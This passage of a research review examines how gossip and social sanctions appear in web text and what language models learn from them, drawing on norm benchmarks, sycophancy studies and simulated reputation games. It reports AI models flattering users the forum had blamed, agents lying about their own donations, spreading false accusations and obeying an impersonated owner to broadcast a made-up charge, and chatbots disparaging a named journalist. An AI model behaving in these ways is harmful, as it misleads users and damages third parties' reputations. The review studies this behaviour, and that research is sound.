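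For each post, the researchers calculated the percentage of verdicts that blamed the post's author, giving more weight to comments that other users had endorsed. The average was 31%. The table shows some of the types of post, and a post could belong to more than one.

| What the person may have done | Share of posts | Average share of verdicts against the author |
|---|---|---|
| Something a friend, partner or relative disapproved of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
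| Overreacted | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Failed to do what a friend, partner or relative expected | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Caused harm by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Had a feeling that might be wrong | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Passed judgement on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Commenters were harshest about cheating in a situation that depended on trust (45.3%) and about lying (43.2%), and less harsh about deliberate harm (39.2%). Yudkin and colleagues warn against concluding that people mind lying more than violence, because people seldom ask the forum about serious violence. The forum mostly attracts people who have some doubt about what they did, so Tano, who knew he shouldn't hide meat, probably wouldn't have posted. For the same reason, 31% is not the rate at which people condemn broken norms in general.

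The dilemmas do not seem unique to Reddit. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to match the US population, about a time they had worried about being in the wrong. The types of dilemma common on the forum tended to be common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73), and the types commenters condemned most tended to be those a separate group of raters thought most wrong (0.68). A model could therefore learn from the forum roughly which everyday acts Americans disapprove of.

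### Act, judgement and consequence

Besa's remark to Odi described an act, a judgement and a consequence. None of the taxonomies or forum datasets above measures how often all three appear together in web text.

Posts on the Reddit forum nearly always include the first two, once people have commented. Consequences are harder to find. The story about the salesman includes one mild sanction, the friend's disapproval, which the strangers then overruled. But people usually post while a quarrel is still going on. The author may not know yet whether her sister will speak to her again, and someone who asks about a plan they haven't carried out has no consequences to report.

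Some people later edit their posts to add what happened. Lourie and colleagues removed these additions by retrieving the original text, because an edit might have revealed the verdict they wanted models to predict. Their dataset would therefore contain fewer accounts of consequences than a crawl of the same pages might.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that posts on another Reddit forum, where people confess to things, lack an explicit moral framing, so readers may learn about an act without seeing it judged. By contrast, each of the 12,000 entries in Moral Stories, a research collection described in *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024), gives a norm, an act that keeps it, an act that breaks it, and the consequences of both. Researchers who used these stories to test models' moral judgements left out the consequences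 because those would have given away why an act was right or wrong.

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how often web text links events. The researchers took three-sentence passages from Dolma and looked for things that happened at a particular time, such as "walked" or "noticed". Only 35% of passages contained two such events, even though the researchers had deliberately favoured passages that told a story. Describing an offence and its actual penalty takes at least two events, so most short passages could not do it. A whole page might, but a link between events need not have anything to do with norms. For example, walking into a room and then noticing who is there counts as a causal link.

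Johnson and colleagues also found that Reddit text scored high both for conflict and for showing events from someone's point of view. Pages about crime and law scored high for conflict but quite low for point of view. A Reddit post is more likely to describe how it felt to be left out of a wedding, while a crime report is more likely to describe a theft from the outside. These are averages, and Reddit posts varied more than the sample as a whole.

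Crime news may be the best place to find offences and penalties together. A trial report typically describes the alleged offence and gives the verdict and any sentence. News coverage of a politician's affair often ends with a resignation. But the first report of an arrest can't include the outcome, and a later acquittal may be reported on another page or not at all.

Wettig and colleagues' tables don't include a figure for crime news, but they found that topic and format were nearly independent overall. If that held for crime and news, multiplying their shares (3.1% and 9.0%) would give about 0.3% of the corpus. The true share is probably higher, because crime is a more common topic in journalism than on the web as a whole. The same calculation for comment sections about social life gives 0.4%, which is probably too low for a similar reason.

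The penalties differ as well. A court can send a thief to prison, but most of the offences on the Reddit forum are not crimes, and people fear that a sister or colleague will stop speaking to them. A model trained on penalties mainly through crime news would get many examples of prison and far fewer that help explain why nobody asked Tano to hunt.

### How online talk distorts the record

People write about what is unusual. Lourie and colleagues cite this reporting bias as a reason to distrust both fiction and nonfiction as guides to the moral situations people actually face. The overall impression may be false even if every report is true, as with the mostly negative notes in the laboratory experiment.

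The bias can also make punishment look more certain than it is. In a hypothetical town, ten people shoplift in a week, the police catch two, and the local paper reports both arrests. Someone who knew the town only from the paper would think the police caught every shoplifter, when they caught only 20%.

The strangers who give verdicts on the Reddit forum can't punish a poster as her family can, for example by no longer inviting her to dinner. Her family might punish her for something that 90% of commenters excuse. Different groups of strangers also reach different verdicts. When Yudkin and colleagues had paid participants judge 5,090 of the posts, the participants' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with those on Reddit. This suggests that the two groups shared many standards but often disagreed about particular cases.

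Some communities barely appear in this text. Dolma is almost entirely in English, and 44% of Reddit's users are aged 18 to 29. Yudkin and colleagues think that people in more collectivist societies might worry even more about obligations to relatives, but they had no data to test this. The Ju/'hoansi criticised each other aloud in camp, and much of what English speakers can read about this comes from anthropologists such as Wiessner.

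AI agents now write some online talk. Hua and colleagues compared PTT, a human forum, with Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write the posts. Moltbook gained more than two million posts in its first seven weeks, and gossip appeared in 5.8% of its conversational posts. Somebody challenged the original judgement in 65% of the PTT threads the researchers examined, compared with 21% on Moltbook. If developers collect such pages along with human forums, a smaller share of the text will be gossip, and people will seem to agree about right and wrong more often than they do.

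## What language models learn about sanctions from text

In pretraining, developers score a language model only on how well it predicts text, but learning about a reported sanction can improve that score.

### How a reported penalty improves prediction

Suppose a forum post describes a guest who insulted his host at dinner, and ends "after that nobody invited him". For simplicity, we can treat the ending as a single piece of text. If a model gives this ending a probability of 0.05, its loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.40, the loss falls to about 0.9.

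A model predicts social sanctions in stories better when it takes account of what the person did. Suppose the training text contains 100 stories about dinners, and the guest insults the host in ten of them. Four of those ten stories end with nobody inviting him again, as does one of the other 90. A model that ignores what the guest did can do no better than give this ending a probability of 0.05 in every story. Its average loss on predicting whether the ending appears is then about 0.20 per story. A model that distinguishes insults from other behaviour can give the ending a probability of 0.40 after an insult and about 0.01 otherwise, which reduces the average loss to about 0.12. Training therefore favours internal numbers that reflect which acts draw which reactions.

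When a guest insults his host and people go on inviting him, the better model's loss is 0.51, compared with 0.05 for the model that ignores the insult. Its total loss over the ten stories is still lower, because its loss is about 2.1 lower on each of the four stories in which the guest is shunned and less than 0.5 higher on each of the other six. Average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of shunning matches its frequency in the text. That frequency measures how often writers report the penalty, which may be much higher than how often guests suffer it.

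A model can also predict the offence from the penalty. It will do better at continuing "Nobody invites him any more because he" if it has learned what people get shunned for.

None of this punishes the model for anything it does. If the guest in the story insults his host, training raises the probability of both the insult and the neighbours' reaction. A model must be good at predicting what thieves do to be good at continuing stories about theft. Odi may share his next antelope because he doesn't want to end up like Tano, but pretraining does not determine which of Tano, Besa or Odi a model should act like.

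Developers try to settle that in later stages. They usually train the model on example conversations in which an assistant responds well (supervised fine-tuning), and then on pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference training). A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Most of the tests below used models that had also been through the later stages, so they can't show exactly what pretraining contributed.

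### Norms that models know

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating.

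GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. Their average error was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model was still closer to the averages than 553 of the participants. On the same measure, GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 98.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

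The comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus but knows that most people disagree would score badly. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, dealt with this by asking 320 people to estimate the norms for the same 555 scenarios. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than people were on average.

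The models in the first study tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church a 2.7, whereas Americans gave it a 6.4, and two of the other three models also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models overrated kissing at the movies, by between 1.5 and 3 points. The researchers attribute this to films and books, which often show couples kissing in cinemas but seldom show how this affects the people around them. If so, the models got the norm wrong because the text left out the disapproval. But nobody has traced these errors to particular training text.

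Language models are much less accurate about how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates of each society's average ratings with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The differences the models predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. For a typical scenario, their estimates of which societies were stricter also matched the survey only weakly, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

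The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. The more often people gave vulgarity as their reason for objecting to a behaviour, the better the models predicted where people objected to it. Eriksson and colleagues think this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. That fits the idea that models learn norms from talk about breaches, since people seldom tell stories about someone reading a newspaper in the wrong place. However, the survey covered only 15 kinds of behaviour, and the researchers did not examine any training text.

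When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States in three of four cases. In the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. Asking in local languages helped only a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

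Most of the people surveyed were students, so the averages may not represent whole countries. The student sample probably doesn't explain the weak results, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about students. The models may also know more than their answers showed.

### Who gossips, who confronts and who does nothing

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of how people react to someone who breaks a norm, which ratings of an act's appropriateness don't measure. They asked 871 Americans how different observers would react to 450 everyday breaches, such as wearing a friend's underwear. The options included gossip, verbal confrontation, staying away and doing nothing. Six language models answered the same questions.

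People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship with the offender. They chose doing nothing 22% of the time for family and close friends, 38% for colleagues and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. They chose confrontation less often for more distant relationships, from 35% for family and close friends to 8% for strangers.

The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Some shifted towards inaction for strangers, but they were less accurate about strangers than about friends and family. When the researchers asked what observers should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

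One possible cause, according to Rai and colleagues, is training text with too much outrage and too little everyday restraint. They also suggest that later training may reward decisive answers or push models towards condemnation. They could not tell these causes apart because they tested no base models.

Their benchmark also measured what people expect observers to do rather than what observers actually did. People may overestimate how often others punish, in which case the models are even further from the truth than reported. A user who asks a chatbot how her friends will react to something might then get a needlessly frightening answer.

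### From knowing a rule to following it

In all these tests, the researcher points out the act and asks about it, but a robot fetching a cup has to notice for itself that the cup belongs to somebody. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three models pictures of 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal such as getting to the other side of a road, and had them write a list of actions. The model could always reach the goal either by following an unstated norm, such as using the crossing, or by breaking it.

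The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Without a reminder, no model washed the dishes when a norm called for it, but models did so in 42.7% of trials when given the rule.

Another comparison suggests that the models failed to notice what mattered in the picture, rather than ignoring rules they knew. When Zhao and colleagues gave one model, Gemini 3 Pro, five general norms from a large collection, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant objects and people in words, without mentioning any norm, it rose to 67.1%. The model apparently had enough knowledge to work out what to do once it had that description. Even when given the exact rule, though, the three models broke it in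 more than a third of trials.

Familiar norms are also the easiest for a model that has learned from text. For *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary rules that no model could have read about, such as odd ways of queueing. A model entered a simulated café or shop as a newcomer and moved around for 200 steps among six to ten characters. Whenever anyone broke the rule, a red cross visible to everyone appeared on the offender. The model had to work out the rule and then carry out new tasks without breaking it.

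Claude Opus 5, the best of the models, completed 55.3% of the new tasks without a violation. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44.0%, but this rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule. The models improved their guesses mainly after receiving a red cross themselves. They learned less from crosses given to other characters, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong guess at the rule while other characters broke the supposed rule 173 times without penalty, and it revised the guess only after being penalized itself. Most human players, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or about equally on that and their own mistakes.

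So models that have absorbed a lot of other people's experience from text can still be poor at learning from what happens to others in a new setting. Li and colleagues also tried training a small model on similar tasks. Its success rate with unfamiliar rules rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from what happened to others. However, the setting had no gossip, whereas a newcomer to a real café could ask somebody what the red cross was for.

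*Reading the Room* (2026) describes a similar test with written conversations, in which a norm might be to put a smiley face in every reply. Some characters also had personal habits, such as writing in lower case, which a newcomer should not mistake for the norm. Even with a leading model, success varied a lot between norms.

### Advice to people the forum had blamed

The clearest conflict between what models learn from text and how they respond to users appears in tests using posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

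The 51% measures more than flattery. Because the forum had blamed every one of these posters, any honest disagreement with it would also count as siding with the user, and paid participants in the study by Yudkin and colleagues often disagreed with the forum too. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that backing both sides of the same quarrel is a clearer sign of flattery, since both can't be right. Researchers can test for this by rewriting a post from the other person's point of view.

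Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, avoided the problem by comparing each model with itself. They asked seven models to evaluate "the narrator" in each of 200 posts from the forum, as though the post were about somebody else, and then sent the same post as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was horrible at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. When asked about the narrator, a model called this highly unethical. When the same story came from the user, it said this must have been a surprising and intense experience, and added mildly that jurors should be impartial.

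The models failed to blame the user in between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the cases in which they had blamed the narrator. Changes in the other direction were rare. The models could therefore produce the critical judgement but often did not give it to the person it concerned. The prompts may explain part of the gap, because the first asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post. They can't explain all of it, because for most models the gap grew when the researchers added that the user had recently been feeling lonely or distressed, which did not change what the user had done.

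The Ju/'hoansi usually criticised an offender within his hearing. These models behaved more like the Dutch participants who told somebody else instead, although models do not face retaliation.

### Where the siding with users comes from

Many researchers have blamed preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the average of four measures, including emotionally validating users whom the forum had blamed and accepting the user's description of a situation without questioning it.

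| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

The large increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate an assistant. Preference training added little or nothing. Pretraining seems to supply part of the habit, because the base models already accepted most users' framing of events, though they comforted people much less often.

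Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because other models that had been through it wrote many of the example conversations. The models in all three families are also small, and larger ones might differ. But the results suggest that a few million example conversations can greatly change how a model treats an offender, whatever it learned from the forum about who was in the wrong.

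After this change, a model trained on millions of reproaches can shield the people who ask it for advice from reproach. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a version that affirmed their actions were surer afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly.

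### Kevin Roose's reputation among chatbots

Chatbots are less protective of people who aren't in the conversation. In 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times, published an account of a disturbing exchange with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and the story went viral. Later, according to RTTNews' *Do AI chatbots gossip about users*, friends sent him screenshots of what other chatbots said about him. Google's Gemini wrote that his journalism relied on sensationalism. Meta's Llama 3 produced a long rant that accused him of manipulating his sources and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

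*AI gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) uses a recent case to argue that chatbots can gossip as well as make things up. The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, which presents their work, discusses Roose and mentions chatbots that have falsely linked people to bribery, embezzlement and sexual harassment. On the broad definition, Roose is an absent target and the user is a receiver. It is harder to say whether a program can be a sender, since it has no relationship with either of them. But a reader who thinks less of Roose because of what a chatbot wrote has still imposed a reputational sanction on him.

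Roose's explanation, quoted in Longreads, was that the systems had "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot" and so saw him as a threat. The association is plausible, since many articles about Sydney named him, and a model trained on them would give a higher probability to words about Sydney after his name. But a model wouldn't need to see him as a threat, or have anything at stake, to produce "I hate Kevin Roose". It could have learned how an offended chatbot in a story would talk about the man who exposed it.

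The public evidence does not show that web text caused the answers. Models from different companies gave unfavourable answers, which suggests a shared source, and they train on much of the same web. But some chatbots also search the web while answering, so they may have been summarising pages they had just found. Others may have invented the accusations. People are also more likely to send a reporter a screenshot of a chatbot insulting him than one praising him, so the screenshots don't show how common such answers were. RTTNews reports only that researchers believe the negative views "may have spread" through training data.

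A better test would be to ask versions of one model trained before and after the Sydney story the same neutral questions hundreds of times, with web search switched off. The researchers would also ask about equally well-known technology reporters who had never written about Sydney. If only the later version was hostile to Roose, and it was not hostile to the other reporters, the coverage would be the likely cause. To confirm this, the researchers would have to retrain the model without those articles.

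### What happens when researchers change the training text

The nearest experiment of that kind concerns talk about AI rather than gossip about people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The models then answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with a good option and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AIs behaving badly, as roughly 1% of the text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9%. After identical later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained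 on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, so reading about misbehaviour did not have a consistent effect. Models may also act differently from how they answer two-choice questions. Still, the experiment shows that text about how one kind of character behaves can affect what a model chooses when it answers as that character.

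To find out what gossip contributes, researchers could train one model on a corpus in which other text replaces the same amount of gossip, forums and news. They could train a second on the full corpus, and a third on a corpus missing an equal amount of randomly chosen text, to check whether any large deletion does harm. They could train a fourth on a corpus that keeps every page but omits the sentences reporting what happened to the offender. This corpus would still include Tano hiding a haunch and Besa calling him greedy, but not his companions' decision to stop hunting with him.

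The researchers would then need to measure rules, penalties and conduct separately. They could measure rules with ratings of everyday behaviour like those collected by Strimling and colleagues. They could measure penalties by asking who would react to an offence and how, and counting the cases in which nobody would. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) has suitable stories, in which a person who breaks a norm may meet with silence, gentle advice or a harsher response, and bystanders who fail to object may get into trouble too. The researchers could measure conduct with ordinary tasks in which breaking an unstated rule is quicker. They should measure knowledge in the base models and again after identical later training, since the later stages can change so much.

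A model trained without gossip could probably still learn from novels and etiquette guides that people shouldn't shout in church, but it might be worse at predicting which relative stops calling after a quarrel. If forums make models expect too much punishment, it might become more accurate about strangers, who mostly do nothing when someone breaks a norm. The model's own behavior is harder to predict, because removing gossip would remove both offenders it might imitate and the consequences they suffered.

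Cleaning the corpus would be difficult, because forums contain much besides gossip, and gossip also appears in blogs and novels. The experiment would also be expensive. Each model in Tice and colleagues' experiment took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip and was still too weak for tasks that require tools or many steps.

Adding text to the training data would take less work than removing it. Researchers could invent a village where nobody may whistle on the bridge, and write thousands of forum posts and news items about it. They could train one model on texts that mention only the villagers' disapproval, and another on texts that also say whistlers lose their place at the harvest supper. They could then ask both models about the rule and the penalty, and have each write about what a visitor with a tune in his head does as he crosses the bridge. Finally, they could give each model a task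 to carry out itself in the village, where whistling would be the quickest way to call the ferry.

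## Simulated games in which language models gossip

Researchers have several copies of a trained language model play characters, called agents, who can send messages about each other. The researchers then observe whom each agent helps. Training ends before a game starts, so the games show what a model can do with gossip rather than what it learned from web text.

Earlier simulations used information about past behaviour instead of gossip. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used the donation game. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably came to cooperate, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to donate to each other, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative.

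### Public comments on donors

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents learn about strangers only from what others wrote. Nine agents, all run by the same model, played 36 rounds of the donation game. In each round a donor could give up 1 unit to give a recipient 5, and no two agents met twice. The recipient then posted a message of under 150 words about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.

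Every agent, including the donor being discussed, could read every message. The messages therefore resemble online reviews, or the open criticism in Ju/'hoansi camps, more than gossip about someone absent or unaware.

The prompt described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, and gave it a discount factor γ, which says how much a payoff one turn later is worth today. Agents took turns at giving and receiving. If everyone helps only those with a clean record, an agent who always gives can expect

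−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²),

which is positive when γ exceeds c/b, or 0.2 in this game. Nowak and Sigmund's condition has the same form, with the chance that others know about an act in place of γ. The calculation assumes that the game never ends. If everyone knows which round is the last, the last donor has no reason to give, so the donor before has no reputation worth protecting, and cooperation unravels back to the first round.

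The table shows the percentage of times donors gave. γ was 0.99 except in the last column, where it was 0.1 and giving was not in the donor's interest.

| Model | "Endless" game, no gossip | "Endless" game, gossip | "36 rounds", gossip | "Endless" game, gossip, low γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
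| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |

Gossip greatly increased giving in the "endless" game with all eight models, though the averages for Qwen3 and Gemini come from only five runs each and have standard errors of more than 20 points. GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time when gossip was possible, even when giving didn't pay, so its 99% giving rate is weak evidence that it was protecting its reputation. DeepSeek in thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, gave only when it should have according to the theory.

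All the games in the table stopped after 36 rounds. The "endless" version differed from the 36-round version only in what the prompt told the agents, but this changed o4-mini's rate of giving from 98% to 2%.

Zhu and colleagues also put much of the reasoning in the prompt. They told agents that messages stayed on record and might affect how others treated the donor later. In the main experiments they also told agents to reason backwards from the last round if there was one, and otherwise to check whether a single departure from their plan would leave them better off. When they removed this advice from the "endless" game, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini gave every time, but Llama's rate of giving fell from 94% to 58% and Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. They concluded that the advice was not essential. That seems right for the strongest models, but the agents were still told how messages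 could affect a donor.

Gossip also helped in a simulated market, where six sellers chose whether to supply good or shoddy products and buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek in thinking mode, the share of good products rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. With o4-mini, the share hardly changed, because sellers already supplied good products 82% of the time without reviews.

### When a verdict is only a number

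Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written comments with a single digit, 0 or 1, without telling the models what either meant. In the "endless" donation game, o4-mini's rate of giving fell from 98% to 20% and Llama's from 94% to 10%. One o4-mini donor said it refused because nobody had agreed what the signals meant, so a good signal might bring no benefit. Once the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini gave 99% of the time and Llama 81%. Qwen3 reached only 36%, about half its rate with written comments.

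This is the study's best evidence that models carry over something useful from their training. The models needed no instructions explaining that "harmful" is a criticism or that other readers would read it as one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation may depend partly on assumptions about reputation and punishment that models learned in pretraining. But the models could have learned what "harmful" means from any kind of text, so the result doesn't show that they needed gossip to learn it.

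### Choosing whether to gossip, and to whom

Recipients in that game had to post a comment, but Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents decide whether to gossip. After each encounter in their system, RepuNet, an agent reports how satisfied it is with the other's behaviour and whether it wants to tell anyone. If so, it picks a listener. The listener summarises what it heard and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip it found unbelievable. It then updates its opinion of the target, recorded as a short description and a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to cut ties.

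Twenty agents, all run by GPT-4o mini, played three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and in the third, agents invested money with each other. The prompts for the first game described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic and cooperative. The table shows the percentage who cooperated, joined or completed an investment as agreed, averaged over the last five rounds.

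| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Removing gossip made little difference. These agents could meet repeatedly and choose their partners, so they could learn from experience whom to avoid. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, agents never met the same partner twice and could learn about a new one only from comments.

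The 9% cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is surprising, because it would have been at least 50% if the ten "altruistic" agents had always cooperated. Asking agents to keep track of reputations therefore affected their behaviour more than describing half of them as kind. Some of the effect could come from the questions themselves, since describing its own reputation after every round reminds an agent that others are judging it. Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results.

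About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. One agent said it wanted to gossip about Isabella, then called her view of the programme "just remarkable". People in the Dutch diary study reported slightly more negative gossip than positive, and players in Feinberg and colleagues' public goods game wrote mostly negative notes. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, which may explain the difference. But most agents also joined the programme, so there was more to praise than to criticise.

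### False accusations and misplaced trust

Some agents in Zhu and colleagues' games spread false reports. After a donor called Jack refused to give, a Gemini agent praised him for cooperating. In another game, a donor also called Jack did give, but a Qwen3 agent announced that he had refused. It condemned him and advised others not to help him, which would have punished him for something he had not done.

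When donors could also report on themselves, Llama agents gave 15% of the time and told the truth in 15% of their reports, as would be expected if they nearly always claimed to have given. Qwen3 agents never gave, and about two-thirds of their reports were false. One reasoned that the recipient would probably contradict it but that lying was still worth a try.

Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that praised each other, falsely accused everyone else and never gave. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than these two, apparently because they checked the accusations against their own experience. However, the average could hide losses by an individual agent that others believed guilty.

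Exclusion can also make mistakes hard to correct. In RepuNet, agents cut ties with those with bad reputations, and an agent with few partners has few chances to prove the gossip wrong. The Ju/'hoansi hunter who left because others believed he had committed incest eventually lived among them again, but he had more than twenty years to recover his reputation.

Agents can spread falsehoods without meaning to deceive. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* describes a small test in which models refused direct requests to lie but passed on false information when the person they worked for presented it as fact. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers posing as an agent's owner gave it a made-up accusation against someone. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. These are single cases, but they show that an agent can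 spread harmful gossip simply by obeying the person it thinks it works for.

Models don't always reward good behaviour either. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that reputation information sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play with the same partner did. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires. Fuller information about a partner's past made cooperation slightly worse.

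Models also disagree about what counts as good behaviour. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) used 43,200 prompts to test whether models would give a good reputation to someone who had helped or refused another person. The models' judgments varied widely when the other person had a bad reputation. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, under which people should refuse to help a cheat. So if agents run by different models read the same accurate report, some might praise a donor whom others condemn. Zhu and colleagues' main experiments could not reveal this problem, because every agent in a game used the same model.

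### Learning about reputation without a language model

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, tested whether a program that hadn't been trained on any text could learn to manage reputations. Several of them had also worked on *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. The program consists of two neural networks that start with no knowledge of the game. One sets how much to donate, from 0 to 1, and the other sends a number between 0 and 1 about each donor it meets. The numbers have no preset meaning, and the program is trained only to increase its own payoff.

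It is hard to learn from payoffs alone because the benefit of a donation arrives late and through other people. A donation a affects the recipient's signal σ, which affects the learner's reputation s, which affects the donation a′ that a later partner makes. Lin and colleagues calculate each of these effects and multiply them. In the simplest case, donating slightly more changes the learner's total payoff, per unit donated, by

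−c + b × (∂a′/∂s) × (∂s/∂σ) × (∂σ/∂a).

Suppose c is 1 and b is 5. Each extra unit the learner donates raises the signal by 1, which raises its reputation by 0.5, and the partner gives 0.8 more for each unit of reputation. The extra unit then brings back 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 2, which is more than c, so the learner should donate more. The full calculation adds up many longer chains of effects, because the partner's response also changes what others say about the partner. The learner can't see how the others make decisions, so it estimates their rules from what they do in public.

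In the main test, one of the learner's two partners gave more when both parties had good reputations, and the other never gave. The learner worked out whom to help and whom to praise, and earned about 99% of the payoff that full cooperation would bring. Learners using standard methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

A program can therefore learn to use reputation without being trained on text about it. But the learner joined a group in which one member already responded to reputations and treated high numbers as praise, much as Odi marries into a camp with established rules. The experiment doesn't show that a group of such learners would invent gossip.

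When each pair met only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation level, and it began to send the same signal about everyone. It had little to gain from informative gossip. Zhu and colleagues' agents also met only once, and the researchers proved that a recipient earns the same whatever it writes if everyone follows the cooperative strategy. Yet most of the language models praised donors who gave, and the reasoning models mostly criticised those who refused. This behaviour may come from human text, later training, or the prompt's suggestion that comments could influence others.

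In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) also trained programs without a language model and found that cooperation depended on how far opinions could spread. In one game, agents who shared a field of apples became more peaceful and left more to regrow. Wu and Silva made reputation part of these agents' reward and fixed the rules for judging others, so the agents did not have to discover that reputation matters.

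### Knowledge from pretraining or from the prompt

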